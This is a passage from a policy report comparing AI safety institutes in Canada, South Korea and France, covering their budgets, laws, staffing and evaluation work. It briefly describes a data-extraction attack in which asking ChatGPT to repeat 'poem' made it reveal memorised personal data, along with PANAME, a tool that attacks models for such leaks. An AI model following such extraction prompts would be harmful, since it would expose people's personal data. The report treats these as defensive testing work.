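A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 led the institute to review OpenAI's safety protocols. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations but had not told the police. Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March, and the company promised a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users. Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine the report and advise him, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. On 10 April he said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing its own report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

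This was new for a body the government had built to fund research. At a minister's request, its staff were now reviewing a company's rules for handling dangerous users, which is different from testing what its models can do.

The government published its new national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* centres on the adoption argument: "Trust makes adoption possible." Ministers want 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent. They cite an international survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and call low trust and low literacy "the binding constraints".

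The strategy also contains evidence against this diagnosis. Among firms that had not adopted AI, 78 percent told Statistics Canada they did not see how it would benefit what they sell. Ministers described this as a "translation problem" rather than resistance. A safety institute can do little for a firm that sees no use for AI. Trust may matter more to individual Canadians, half of whom regard AI as a threat to humanity, but the 60 percent target is for businesses.

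Ministers promised the safety institute another C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) repeated the point about evaluations in the launch announcement. The strategy's list of actions gives no period for the money and does not divide it between CIFAR, the NRC and the ministry's own staff. The division matters because the institute will fund more professors if most of the money goes to CIFAR, but could begin to build a testing team if most goes to the ministry's staff or the NRC. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reported that opposition Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy as a whole "very short on details".

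The same strategy includes a certification scheme to help people recognise trustworthy AI products, and more money for AI standards. Ministers listed both separately from the institute, so at least on paper the institute was not a body for approving products.

### Late 2026

The institute published its first blog post on 8 July 2026, almost 20 months after its launch, on Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page. The post advises people who test AI systems on what information to share. By then the government was also describing the institute's work as a mix of outside research and "in-house expertise".

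The larger changes that autumn were diplomatic. In September Carney proposed a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which governments coordinate the oversight of banks and markets. Solomon said the new body would evaluate AI models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Carney also signed a Finnish and Norwegian call for international control of frontier models. In November Canada signed an international declaration on AI safety and security, along with other governments and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

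When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to proposed domestic rules for chatbots and to C$150 million for Bengio's attempt to build a safer kind of AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026) describes the C$150 million as a joint investment by Canada and Germany. On either account, the project has more money than the institute's two rounds of C$50 million combined. Much as it had in 2017, the government sought out a leading scientist in Montréal and funded his research.

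The agreement that most directly affects the institute's work is the one Canada and Britain renewed on 13 October. The two governments will exchange information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, including sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. If those happen, Canadian staff could learn to test frontier models by working with people who already do it, which would be cheaper than building a laboratory from scratch.

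In Vancouver on 10 November, Solomon said that the institute "looks at model testing, model evaluations, model release, and incident reporting". He gave almost the same list for the proposed international board, so he may have been listing topics of interest more than work the staff already did. He also promised a digital regulator with "teeth" and had tabled a bill on deleting personal data, deepfakes and surveillance pricing (setting each person's price using their data). The bill dealt with harms from ordinary products, while for frontier models he relied on cooperation with other countries and better research.

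That leaves a gap, which Bello (2026) described two weeks earlier in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*. The most capable systems are often unreleased ones that companies use internally, so governments may agree on a danger threshold and never learn that a company has crossed it. Bello wanted Canada and the European Union to jointly demand a view of such models. On its own, the Canadian institute has no legal power to require access from any company. Its clearest access to a leading developer, the look at OpenAI's protocols, came after a mass shooting and a minister's meeting with the chief executive.

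## South Korea: a safety institute inside a state electronics laboratory

The South Korean government put its safety institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory best known for helping to commercialize CDMA mobile networks in the 1990s. A month after the institute opened, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which gave the institute a legal basis. The British and Canadian institutes have no such law, so South Korea is a better test of whether legislation can free an institute from limits set by its host. By late 2026 the Act had changed very little for the institute, partly because ETRI had set fewer limits than its critics suggest.

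### Aiming for third place

President Moon Jae-in's government hoped that its May 2018 AI research and development strategy, worth nearly US$2 billion, would help South Korea catch up with the United States and China by 2022. It followed this with the National Strategy for AI in December 2019, after an official report said that the country lagged behind the United States and Europe. According to *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee 2025), the new target was to become the world's third most digitally competitive country by 2030.

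Moon's conservative successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, kept the same general aim and concentrated on hardware. In 2022 his government promised US$786 million over five years for AI chips and planned to train 7,000 chip specialists. In April 2024 he announced an "AI-Semiconductor Initiative", which included nine technological tasks for government and business and aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI countries.

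One of the nine was AI safety, and a presidential official referred to this list when explaining the planned safety institute, according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. This public statement directly connects a competitiveness strategy to a safety institute, and the British record has no equivalent.

It seems more likely that the international AI summits put safety into South Korea's strategy than that the strategy produced the institute by itself. Yoon announced the initiative five months after the Bletchley summit and six weeks before he was due to co-host the next one in Seoul, so his officials had good reason to include safety. Dutton's 2018 profile of South Korea does not mention the subject.

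### Six months from pledge to opening

Yoon promised the institute on 21 May 2024, in his opening speech at the Seoul summit. The presidential official said the same day that the government was still discussing where to put it and how to fund it. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, then announced that it would go inside ETRI, which his ministry oversees.

Officials visited the British, American and Japanese institutes, and a preparatory committee worked out the details of the plan. On 18 October, officials presented it to a government committee on information technology, which also approved a three-year programme to promote cloud computing at the same meeting. Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported that the institute would have three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, and offices in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul.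 It would start with ten ETRI employees and staff on loan from other organisations, and add about 20 people after 2025.

The plan aimed to improve the scientific understanding of AI safety, develop safety policy, and help Korean AI companies make their products safe. The government also wanted the institute to become a safety "hub" for the Asia-Pacific region, so the interest in national rank carried over into the safety plan.

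The institute opened on 27 November with eight ETRI employees, two fewer than planned. The government expected 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Institute Director*. The newspaper already described the link with ETRI as a limitation, because the institute had too few people for its international work. It noted that the British institute had about 130 staff and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year (about US$135,000 at the exchange rate of late 2025).

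But placing the institute inside ETRI also allowed it to open before the Assembly had passed any law about it, with experienced researchers from the first day. The arrangement is a clear case of layering, since ETRI gained a new unit and continued its other research.

### Help for companies abroad

The ministry chose Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, as the first director, for a term ending in November 2027. At the opening he promised a "collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and said he would make sure Korean AI companies met no obstacles when they went abroad.

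The obstacle he had in mind was European regulation. A week earlier, at the first meeting of the international network in San Francisco, he had talked with European officials about exempting Korean firms from some European rules if they already complied with Korean ones, The Korea Times reported. He also hoped that the AI Basic Act, then still a bill, would be compatible with the EU's AI Act.

Kim's argument differs from the adoption argument that officials used in Britain and Japan, which was about users at home. He wanted foreign regulators to accept Korean safety work so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in every market. This may improve the tests, because European officials have no reason to accept lenient ones. It may also lead the institute to focus on what foreign regulators ask of ordinary products and pay less attention to risks that no regulator yet asks about.

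On opening day, 24 companies, universities and research organisations signed an agreement to form an AI safety consortium. They included Naver, Kakao and KT, three of the country's largest technology companies, as well as Seoul National University and KAIST, a leading science university. According to Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, the members would work with the institute on a safety framework, policy research, including responses to international rules, and technology. Kim said they would share solutions so that safety regulations did not become obstacles.

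Some of these partners make the systems that the institute has to assess. The institute has since helped to assess a Kakao AI system before its use, and in August 2026 the science ministry chose groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to provide a public chatbot and AI agents. That programme would cost 250 billion won in 2027, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, a report on the ministry's budget proposal. The ministry that oversees the institute's host is thus a large customer of companies in the institute's consortium. Canada's institute is in a similar position with Cohere.

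The official tasks were broader than the speeches to companies suggested. At the opening, Kim listed AI that copies itself, autonomous weapons and superintelligence as risks, along with errors, bias and deepfakes. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page now lists AI risks in national security among the duties of its policy section. The other two sections handle evaluation and basic research. The promise to help companies may still have affected how much time the staff spent on the gravest risks.

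### One law for growth and safety

Members of the Assembly introduced the first AI framework bill in July 2020 and many more after it. They merged 19 of these bills into the AI Basic Act, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The science committee approved the merged bill on 26 November 2024, the day before the institute opened, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December. Between those two dates, Yoon declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

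The purpose clause of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* joins the two aims in one sentence. In the translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, the Act is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life "while strengthening national competitiveness".

The rest of the Act follows the same pattern. The official English table of contents (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) lists 17 articles in the chapter on developing AI technology and industry, covering subjects such as start-ups, training data, data centres and overseas expansion, and ten in the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness. Lawmakers have boasted that 80 to 90 percent of the Act is about promotion, which is generous. Only six of the 46 articles, numbers 31 to 36, mainly set duties for companies or the procedures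 around them, and the figure works if all the others count as promotion, including the definitions and penalties.

The Assembly amended the Act twice before it took effect. The new articles, which have hyphenated numbers, are all in the industry chapter. They cover help with the cost of using AI products and two kinds of AI research organisation.

Article 12 of the Act covers the safety institute. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes the institute's role as researching and analysing AI safety risks and cooperating with others. The institute already existed when the Assembly voted, so lawmakers gave legal recognition to a body the ministry had designed. The Act also provided for an AI Policy Center, which the ministry again placed in an existing organisation. The centre opened in June 2026 at the National Information Society Agency to help the country become one of the top three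 in AI (강, 2026, *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*).

Article 32 applies to developers of the largest models. The Act's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, counted as the total used to train a system, though Lee gives it as a speed per second. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the ministry.

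Other duties depend on what a system is used for. "High-impact" AI includes systems of any size used in energy supply, health care, hiring, lending and policing. A company that uses one must publish its plans for reducing risk and protecting users. Both kinds of duty can apply to a very large model used in a hospital. They roughly match the two meanings of safety, with Article 32 closer to the concern with frontier AI.

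The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the government decided not to impose any fines for at least the first year. Lee reports complaints from both start-ups and civil society groups. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups, 98 percent did not feel ready to comply, and some critics had wanted to delay the Act until 2029. Civil society groups objected that companies had to produce assessments and documents but did not have to show that the resulting system was safe.

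The second complaint matters more for the institute's work. A company can write down its risks and report them to the ministry without any outside test of the model. The Act could have required the institute to test at least the few models above the threshold, but Kim's later remarks about access show that it did not.

### What changed after June 2025

After Yoon's removal from office, Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidential election of June 2025. His government kept the institute's name, host and director, as well as the goal of reaching the global top three. Governments of both main parties have sought a top-three place since 2019, though not always in the same ranking.

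The government budgeted 9.9 trillion won (US$6.7 billion at MLex's exchange rate) for AI in 2026, nearly three times the previous year's amount, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The safety institute's budget for the same year was 8.9 billion won (about US$6 million), less than 0.1 percent of the total.

That figure comes from documents that Lee Jeong-heon, a governing-party member of the Assembly, obtained from the ministry and the institute. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reported them in September 2026. The evaluation office had seven people. One worked on laws and standards, and the other six tested whether models would help with cyberattacks, give out dangerous biological information or have weak safeguards. They had five servers with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models),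 two of them rented from a commercial cloud company. Lee's office said this was not enough to test the largest models properly.

The science ministry's budget proposal for 2027 set aside 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, a category that covers testing, deepfakes and ethics as well as the institute's subjects, and 6.149 trillion won for computing, data and building models, 224 times as much. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, with 9.4 trillion won for AI.

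The ratio is a poor guide to whether safety is short of money. One order for advanced GPUs, at 3.85 trillion won, accounts for more than half of the larger sum, and checking a model need not cost as much as building it. Safety spending was also growing, by 36 percent over 2026 and from nothing in 2023. Six testers with five servers are much stronger evidence of a shortage.

The institute has nevertheless taken on new tasks, including evaluating the safety of models in the government's "independent AI foundation model" project, in which companies compete for state support to build Korean models. This is awkward for the science ministry, which pays for the models and also oversees the laboratory that houses the institute. Until June 2026 the institute had published very little about individual results. 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that people in the industry suspected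 it did not want to expose the gap between Korean models and the best foreign ones. Kim then promised to publish nearly everything unless the company refused.

Kim has also started to describe the institute's purpose in terms of world politics. He wants South Korea to offer to check American and Chinese models if the two countries ever need someone else to do it. In *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), he called this a hope that was running ahead of events and said the country would first need frontier technology and better testing. His argument still rests on national standing, but it would lead the government to hire more testers.

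### Whether the law loosened the host's limits

Lee Jeong-heon argues that the institute cannot recruit enough specialists or test independently while it belongs to ETRI. He wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to give it legal independence, its own budget and the right to hire its own staff. The institute still lacked all three eight months after the Act took effect.

It is less clear that ETRI caused the shortages. A host agency can slow hiring and hold down pay, and the complaint about staff goes back to the day the institute opened. But the government sets the budget. Japan's institute also sits inside an older agency, yet its extra budget of late 2025 was many times the Korean institute's funding for 2026. South Korea's ministers could have paid for more engineers and servers at ETRI without changing the law, but they chose to spend the money on building models.

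Independence would help more with the conflict of interest. An institute with its own budget and staff could publish a poor result for a state-funded Korean model with less fear of the consequences. But its money would presumably still come from the science ministry, so how much this helped would depend on whether ministers could cut the budget after an unwelcome report.

The institute lacks regulatory powers because the ministry wanted a body that cooperated with companies and the Act left it in that role, not because it is part of ETRI. Kim told a reporter in November 2026 that the institute neither permits releases nor stops them (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict what it can do.

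Kim is most troubled by the institute's limited access to unreleased models. He said companies do not invite the institute to evaluate a model just because it wants to, so the country would have to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. By then the institute had signed an agreement with OpenAI, and the ministry had signed others with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These agreements cover shared methods and joint tests, mostly in Korean, but evidently do not guarantee access to models before release. Moving the institute out of ETRI would not solve this problem either.

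The Act did make the institute more secure. A minister could have closed a unit of ETRI without asking anyone, but it would be harder to abolish a body that the Assembly has written into law. The institute's survival under Lee Jae-myung is only weak evidence of this, though, because the British institute survived a change of government without a statute.

It is also early to judge the Act, since the government had not yet begun to impose fines. Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from an opposition member, would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Others would loosen requirements on companies, for instance by dropping the duty to label pictures in which AI only corrected the colours.

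In November the government said it would rely first on the Basic Act and existing laws, and write separate laws only for gaps such as defence and security, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026). The science ministry had promised the Assembly a set of safety measures for December. Kim has asked the government for a test site cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could try out risky systems without endangering anyone else's. He also plans a website, possibly opening in early 2027, where the public can report harm from AI.

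## France: a safety institute made of existing agencies

France's safety institute, INESIA, has no host organization, unlike South Korea's, which has one. It consists of four public bodies that already tested or studied digital systems, and two government departments direct it jointly. Two of these six bodies had run much of the national AI strategy. But the work INESIA has published so far mostly reflects the concerns of the national security administration, which had little part in that strategy.

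### What became of the 2018 strategy

President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy in March 2018, just after Cédric Villani delivered his report. He named four priorities: research and higher education, open data, support for the industries that AI would affect most, and an ethical framework. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, reports that the state planned to spend about €1.5 billion in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and committed less than €1.3 billion, though the committed sums are approximate.

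| Strand of the first phase | Planned, € million | Committed, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Officials committed less than a third of the money they had planned for the economy. Research took nearly half of the total, and defence and security more than a quarter. The ethical framework, which had set the French strategy apart in 2018, had no budget strand. According to the auditors, the first phase left out most of what Macron had announced outside research, and about a third of Villani's recommendations were still largely unimplemented in 2025.

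The research money supported four interdisciplinary AI institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, which together have 150 research chairs. An international jury chose them in April 2019, but they only got going in 2021. The state also opened a supercomputer, Jean Zay, outside Paris, which researchers can use cheaply or for free if they publish their results. The four institutes resemble the three Canadian ones of the same period, but the Canadian government later sent its safety grants through that network, while none of the French institutes is a member of INESIA.

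The armed forces ministry managed the defence strand separately, so it never really became part of the strategy. Inria, which does civilian AI research and would later become a member of INESIA, was one of the few links between civilian and military work. In March 2020, five years before INESIA opened, Inria set up a defence unit that has since run more than 70 projects, nearly all of them on AI.

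More than twenty bodies helped to run the first phase, and some had no clearly defined role. The national coordinator for AI started in a digital service under the prime minister and moved in March 2020 to the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), with a team of little more than one deputy. The government had asked Inria in June 2019 to coordinate the research strand. The DGE and Inria are the clearest link between the strategy and the safety institute, since the DGE now helps to steer INESIA and Inria is a member.

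Officials funded the first phase in a similar way, mainly by moving money within existing programmes, so that ministers could announce it quickly without creating new schemes. The auditors found that this made the spending hard to follow, and that the responsible offices had great difficulty compiling consistent figures afterwards. In 2025 the government again avoided creating something new, this time by using existing organisations.

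### A second phase that did not reach most firms

The second phase was meant to spread AI through the economy. The government announced it in late 2021, without first evaluating the earlier phase, and mostly carried it out from 2023. By then ChatGPT had made the plan outdated, and officials had to find money for generative AI, which they had not foreseen. The state eventually planned to spend €1.1 billion, a third less than it had announced, and had used only 35 percent of that by the end of June 2025.

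French companies did well at building AI. At the start of 2023 only one French organisation was working on generative models, and within months about ten were. Between September 2024 and September 2025 France rose from 13th to fifth in the Global AI Index, which ranks countries by AI capacity. But the Cour des comptes concluded that ordinary firms had not adopted AI on the mass scale expected, and it described the schemes meant to encourage adoption as very modest.

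This weakens the adoption argument, as the Canadian survey of firms did, because a safety institute cannot make up for a lack of practical help. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron announced a third phase of the national AI strategy, and business use was again among its main aims.

The first of the auditors' ten recommendations was to set up a general secretariat by the end of 2025 to coordinate AI policy across ministries. The fifth covers trustworthy AI, together with energy use and sustainability. The auditors addressed all ten to the prime minister, and most also to the economy ministry and Inria, but did not name the defence secretariat or the cybersecurity agency. They evidently still saw AI policy mainly as a matter for the economy and research ministries.

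### From a proposed authority to a network

The most developed proposal for a French safety body came from outside government. *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), by Milo Rignell of the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, argued that France was "late" because Britain, the United States and Singapore had all announced institutes at the end of 2023. The think tank had made similar recommendations in April 2023.

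Rignell proposed that the government create an AI Evaluation Centre in 2024 by bringing together people and organisations that already did this work. Parliament would later turn the centre into an authority with its own legal basis. It would evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced systems, help companies manage those risks, and help them comply with the EU's AI Act.

He argued that evaluation is useful however strict the law is. It gives a government with few rules the minimum it needs to step in when a risk becomes unacceptable, and it lets regulators keep strict rules up to date with the technology. This is a good argument for testing, but where there are few rules, it assumes that someone has the power to act on the results, which is presumably why he wanted a law as the second step.

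A government commission reported two months later, in March 2024. Its chairs, the economist Philippe Aghion and the business executive Anne Bouverot, called for investment of about €5 billion a year for five years. They also proposed a world organisation to evaluate AI systems, so they too saw evaluation as a public task. Bouverot later prepared the Paris summit as Macron's envoy, which makes it plausible that the commission's ideas influenced INESIA. But its report was mainly about investment, and it is hard to show that it led to INESIA's particular design.

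The international link is easier to document. Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, presented INESIA as a concrete step in line with the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which France had signed. In a December 2024 review of the strategy for ActuIA, Guillaume Avrin, the national coordinator for AI, wrote that France was the only EU member state in the network of safety institutes and "thus" had a safety institute of its own. INESIA opened almost two months later. France therefore had a place in the network before it had a named body, which supports the view that summit diplomacy set the timing.

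The government has taken something close to Rignell's first step but not the second. Parliamentary politics may be part of the reason. Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, and the new one had no majority. A bill to create an authority would have had to compete for time and votes, which joining existing agencies did not require.

### Six bodies, no legal personality

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, launched INESIA on 31 January 2025. Its structure is simple to describe, although the names are long.

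| Body | Place in INESIA | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) | Steers | Coordination of national security under the prime minister |
| Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) | Steers | Industrial policy and the national AI strategy |
| ANSSI | Member | Cybersecurity |
| Inria | Member | Computer science and AI research |
| LNE, the national metrology laboratory | Member | Measurement and product testing |
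| PEReN, a digital expertise unit | Member | Data analysis for the state's digital regulators |

Among the members, LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. ANSSI knew how attackers get into computer networks, and Inria had researchers who would have been hard to recruit into a new office. Avrin also pointed to French successes in European competitions to run AI testing facilities. France probably started with more relevant test experience than Japan or Canada did, although most of it was with specialised systems and little was with frontier models.

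INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hire people, sign contracts or go to court in its own name. Its researchers and engineers work for the member bodies, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, an account of an event in December 2026. France 2030, the state investment plan that also paid for the second phase of the strategy, supports the institute, but a member or a ministry would have to hold the money. Neither ANSSI nor LNE gives a total for the institute's staff or budget.

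INESIA has no legal mandate either. In April 2026 a compliance guide by the vendor Glacis (2026) described it as a coordination body "without a statutory designation". A vendor's guide is a weak source, but its description is consistent with INESIA not being a legal entity. According to the same guide, ANSSI had just received the cybersecurity tasks under the EU AI Act, while a bill to name all the French authorities responsible for the Act was still before Parliament. New legal responsibilities are therefore going to a member of the network rather than to INESIA itself.

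It is hard to tell from the members' own budgets what resources they have for testing AI. The SGDSN, which includes ANSSI, received €318 million for 2026, €23 million more than the year before, according to a summary by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. The Sénat's full opinion on that budget shows that much of the increase already had a purpose. ANSSI, some of whose staff evaluate AI models, also had to carry out a new national cybersecurity strategy and prepare for two European directives. The Sénat noted that the 2025 allocation had been too small and had needed topping up during the year.

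Inria has the most clearly identified funding for AI evaluation. In September 2026 it launched a €13.5 million research programme to evaluate the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). France 2030 funds the programme, and Inria runs it as the national agency for digital research programmes, an arrangement similar to Canada's use of CIFAR. The funding is a little over 1 percent of what the state planned for the strategy's second phase.

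### Security from one side, industry from the other

On paper, the economy ministry has a larger share of INESIA than the SGDSN does. Its DGE steers the institute jointly with the SGDSN, PEReN is administratively attached to the DGE, and LNE answers to the minister for industry. ANSSI is the only member agency under the SGDSN.

At the launch, officials and members presented INESIA as a way to protect national security, reassure users and raise France's standing in AI. Campus France quoted the aim of "guaranteeing national security in this field". Chappaz said the institute would build trust and let people "use AI in confidence", as Indiplomacy reported. LNE expected it to help place France among the world leaders in AI and to give French companies practical answers.

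The SGDSN and ANSSI do security work that a university laboratory could not. The SGDSN prepares the defence councils at which the president and senior ministers settle military and security questions, which gives it close access to the people who decide on security. On 14 October 2026 Macron devoted a whole council to AI, which Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, compared with the treatment of nuclear weapons and space. Around the Paris summit, ANSSI organised a crisis exercise with public bodies and companies on cyber threats to AI systems, and it published the lessons in September 2025.

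The DGE contributes links to companies and responsibility for the strategy, but it has a possible conflict of interest. It is supposed to help French AI firms grow, and it jointly steers the institute that may have to report that one of their models is unsafe. South Korea's science ministry has the same problem. The conflict is milder in France in one respect, because the DGE shares control with a department that gains nothing from a model's commercial success. But if the two departments disagreed, the institute has no legally established director who could publish over the objections of either.

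In November 2026 Macron joined the two arguments in a Paris Call on AI safety, which the Élysée published as *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026). Its signatories describe reliable AI as an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress, and want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". It is probably the declaration that Canada signed that month. By then, the argument that French ministers made for ethics in 2018 had become standard diplomatic language.

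### What INESIA had published by December 2026

INESIA held a scientific day and published its first work on 7 December 2026, a little over 22 months after its launch. ANSSI lists the four strands of this work.

- Cybersecurity: how far AI models can contribute to an attack on a computer system.
- AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. The account repeats the cybersecurity description here word for word, probably by mistake.
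- Chemical, biological and related risks: what sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry the models give out.
- Information manipulation: what position models take on the narratives that circulate in public debate.

The main product was a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity, which ANSSI, Inria and PEReN wrote together. It starts from the fact that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematics and do complex technical work. Defenders can also use these skills to find weaknesses in their own systems quickly. The state can therefore use such an evaluation to judge both how worried ANSSI should be about attackers and which tools the agency could adopt itself.

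At its launch, INESIA had three missions: to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, to secure advanced models, and to support regulation. The work it has chosen to present is narrower. ANSSI described the purpose of all the work it presented in December 2026 as adapting the state's response to AI risks for national security, though the work also supports the application of the AI Act. LNE, whose expertise is closest to the first mission, did not co-write the cybersecurity report. However, LNE and Inria have their own programmes on reliability, and the December event was mainly about national security.

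This fits poorly with the idea that the strategy years shaped the institute. The economy ministry ran the AI strategy and supervises most of the bodies in the network, yet security questions came first. A likelier explanation is that AI became more dangerous in ways that mattered to the SGDSN, and that the institute's members had the methods and motive to respond.

The strand on information manipulation is unusual. French evaluators measure how chatbots respond to disputed political stories, whereas the British government told its institute in 2025 not to work on freedom of speech. The evaluators justify this work by the need to detect foreign interference, which is already one of the SGDSN's tasks. These tests could catch problems that a test for weapons knowledge would miss, such as a model that repeats a hostile state's propaganda. They also bring a security department close to judging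 which political answers are acceptable, so the details of the method matter a good deal.

INESIA's plans for 2027 include better evaluation methods, monitoring and diagnosis of incidents, and closer technical work with the other countries' institutes. Its members also want "sovereign" skills in adversarial testing, wording that recalls the British taskforce's original aim.

French commentators have drawn the same connection between AI safety and national rank. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described France as far behind the United States and China in making models and trying to become influential in AI safety instead. For a government in that position, developing good tests is a cheaper way to gain influence than building a frontier model.

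### A light network or an independent authority

Supporters of the network can argue first that France already had skilled evaluators at LNE, ANSSI and Inria. A new authority would have had to hire the same people, probably from those bodies, and might have weakened each of them.

They can also point to delays in Parliament. Loupia noted that security duties for companies depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had still not debated in full session almost two years after the EU's deadline. The bill to name the AI Act authorities was also stuck in the spring of 2026. If Macron's government had insisted on a law before opening an institute, France might well still not have one. The EU's AI Office also already has powers over the developers of general-purpose models, so a French authority would partly duplicate it. The case for national powers is therefore weaker in France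 than in Britain, which has no such body.

The speed advantage of using existing agencies seems limited. The government could announce the network at once, but the network took almost two years to publish anything substantial, slightly longer than the Canadian institute took to publish its first blog post. A body with its own staff might have opened later but produced results sooner. This is uncertain, because testing frontier models also requires computing power and access to the models, which legal personality would not provide.

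It is also unclear what INESIA adds to its members' work. On the day of INESIA's scientific event, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN released another tool, PANAME, together with the data protection authority, CNIL, which is not a member. *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026) describes it as an open-source library that attacks a model to check whether it has memorised personal data. Asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it reveal such data. The four bodies evidently did not need INESIA to build a useful test together. If agencies cooperate well without an institute, the institute's value has to come from setting priorities and speaking for France abroad.

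A network is weakest at setting priorities. In August 2026 ANSSI, which was receiving many requests to assess products that contain AI, put out a tender for a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). ANSSI already belonged to an institute that included a laboratory specialising in measurement and a leading research centre, so one might have expected them to provide that opinion. It may have wanted an outsider's view, or its partners may have been too busy.

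The strategy's history gives a more general reason for doubt. The Cour des comptes cited BigScience, a research project that trained a language model called Bloom, which the auditors rated about as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the same period. Bloom was a scientific success, but France never turned it into anything like ChatGPT because nobody had the authority to bring companies and enough money together behind it. A project with many capable participants and weak leadership can do good work and then stall. INESIA has the same kind of structure, and its two steering departments have less reason to share a goal than BigScience's researchers did.

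INESIA is less independent than Rignell's proposed authority, whose mandate only Parliament could have changed. INESIA's tasks depend on agreement between government departments. A presidential election is due in spring 2027, and the next government could merge, rename or drop the institute without a parliamentary vote. The British institute survived a change of government, but it had its own staff, a chair and a long-term promise of funding, which make an organisation harder to close.

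As a middle course, the government could keep the network and give it a permanent secretariat, a published budget and a director who can release results without asking both departments. The auditors proposed something similar for AI policy as a whole. These changes would not require a law, so they would not have to wait for the National Assembly. The institute would still have no power over companies, and a government that wanted a stronger guarantee of independence would need to take Rignell's second step.

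## Budgets and legal powers compared

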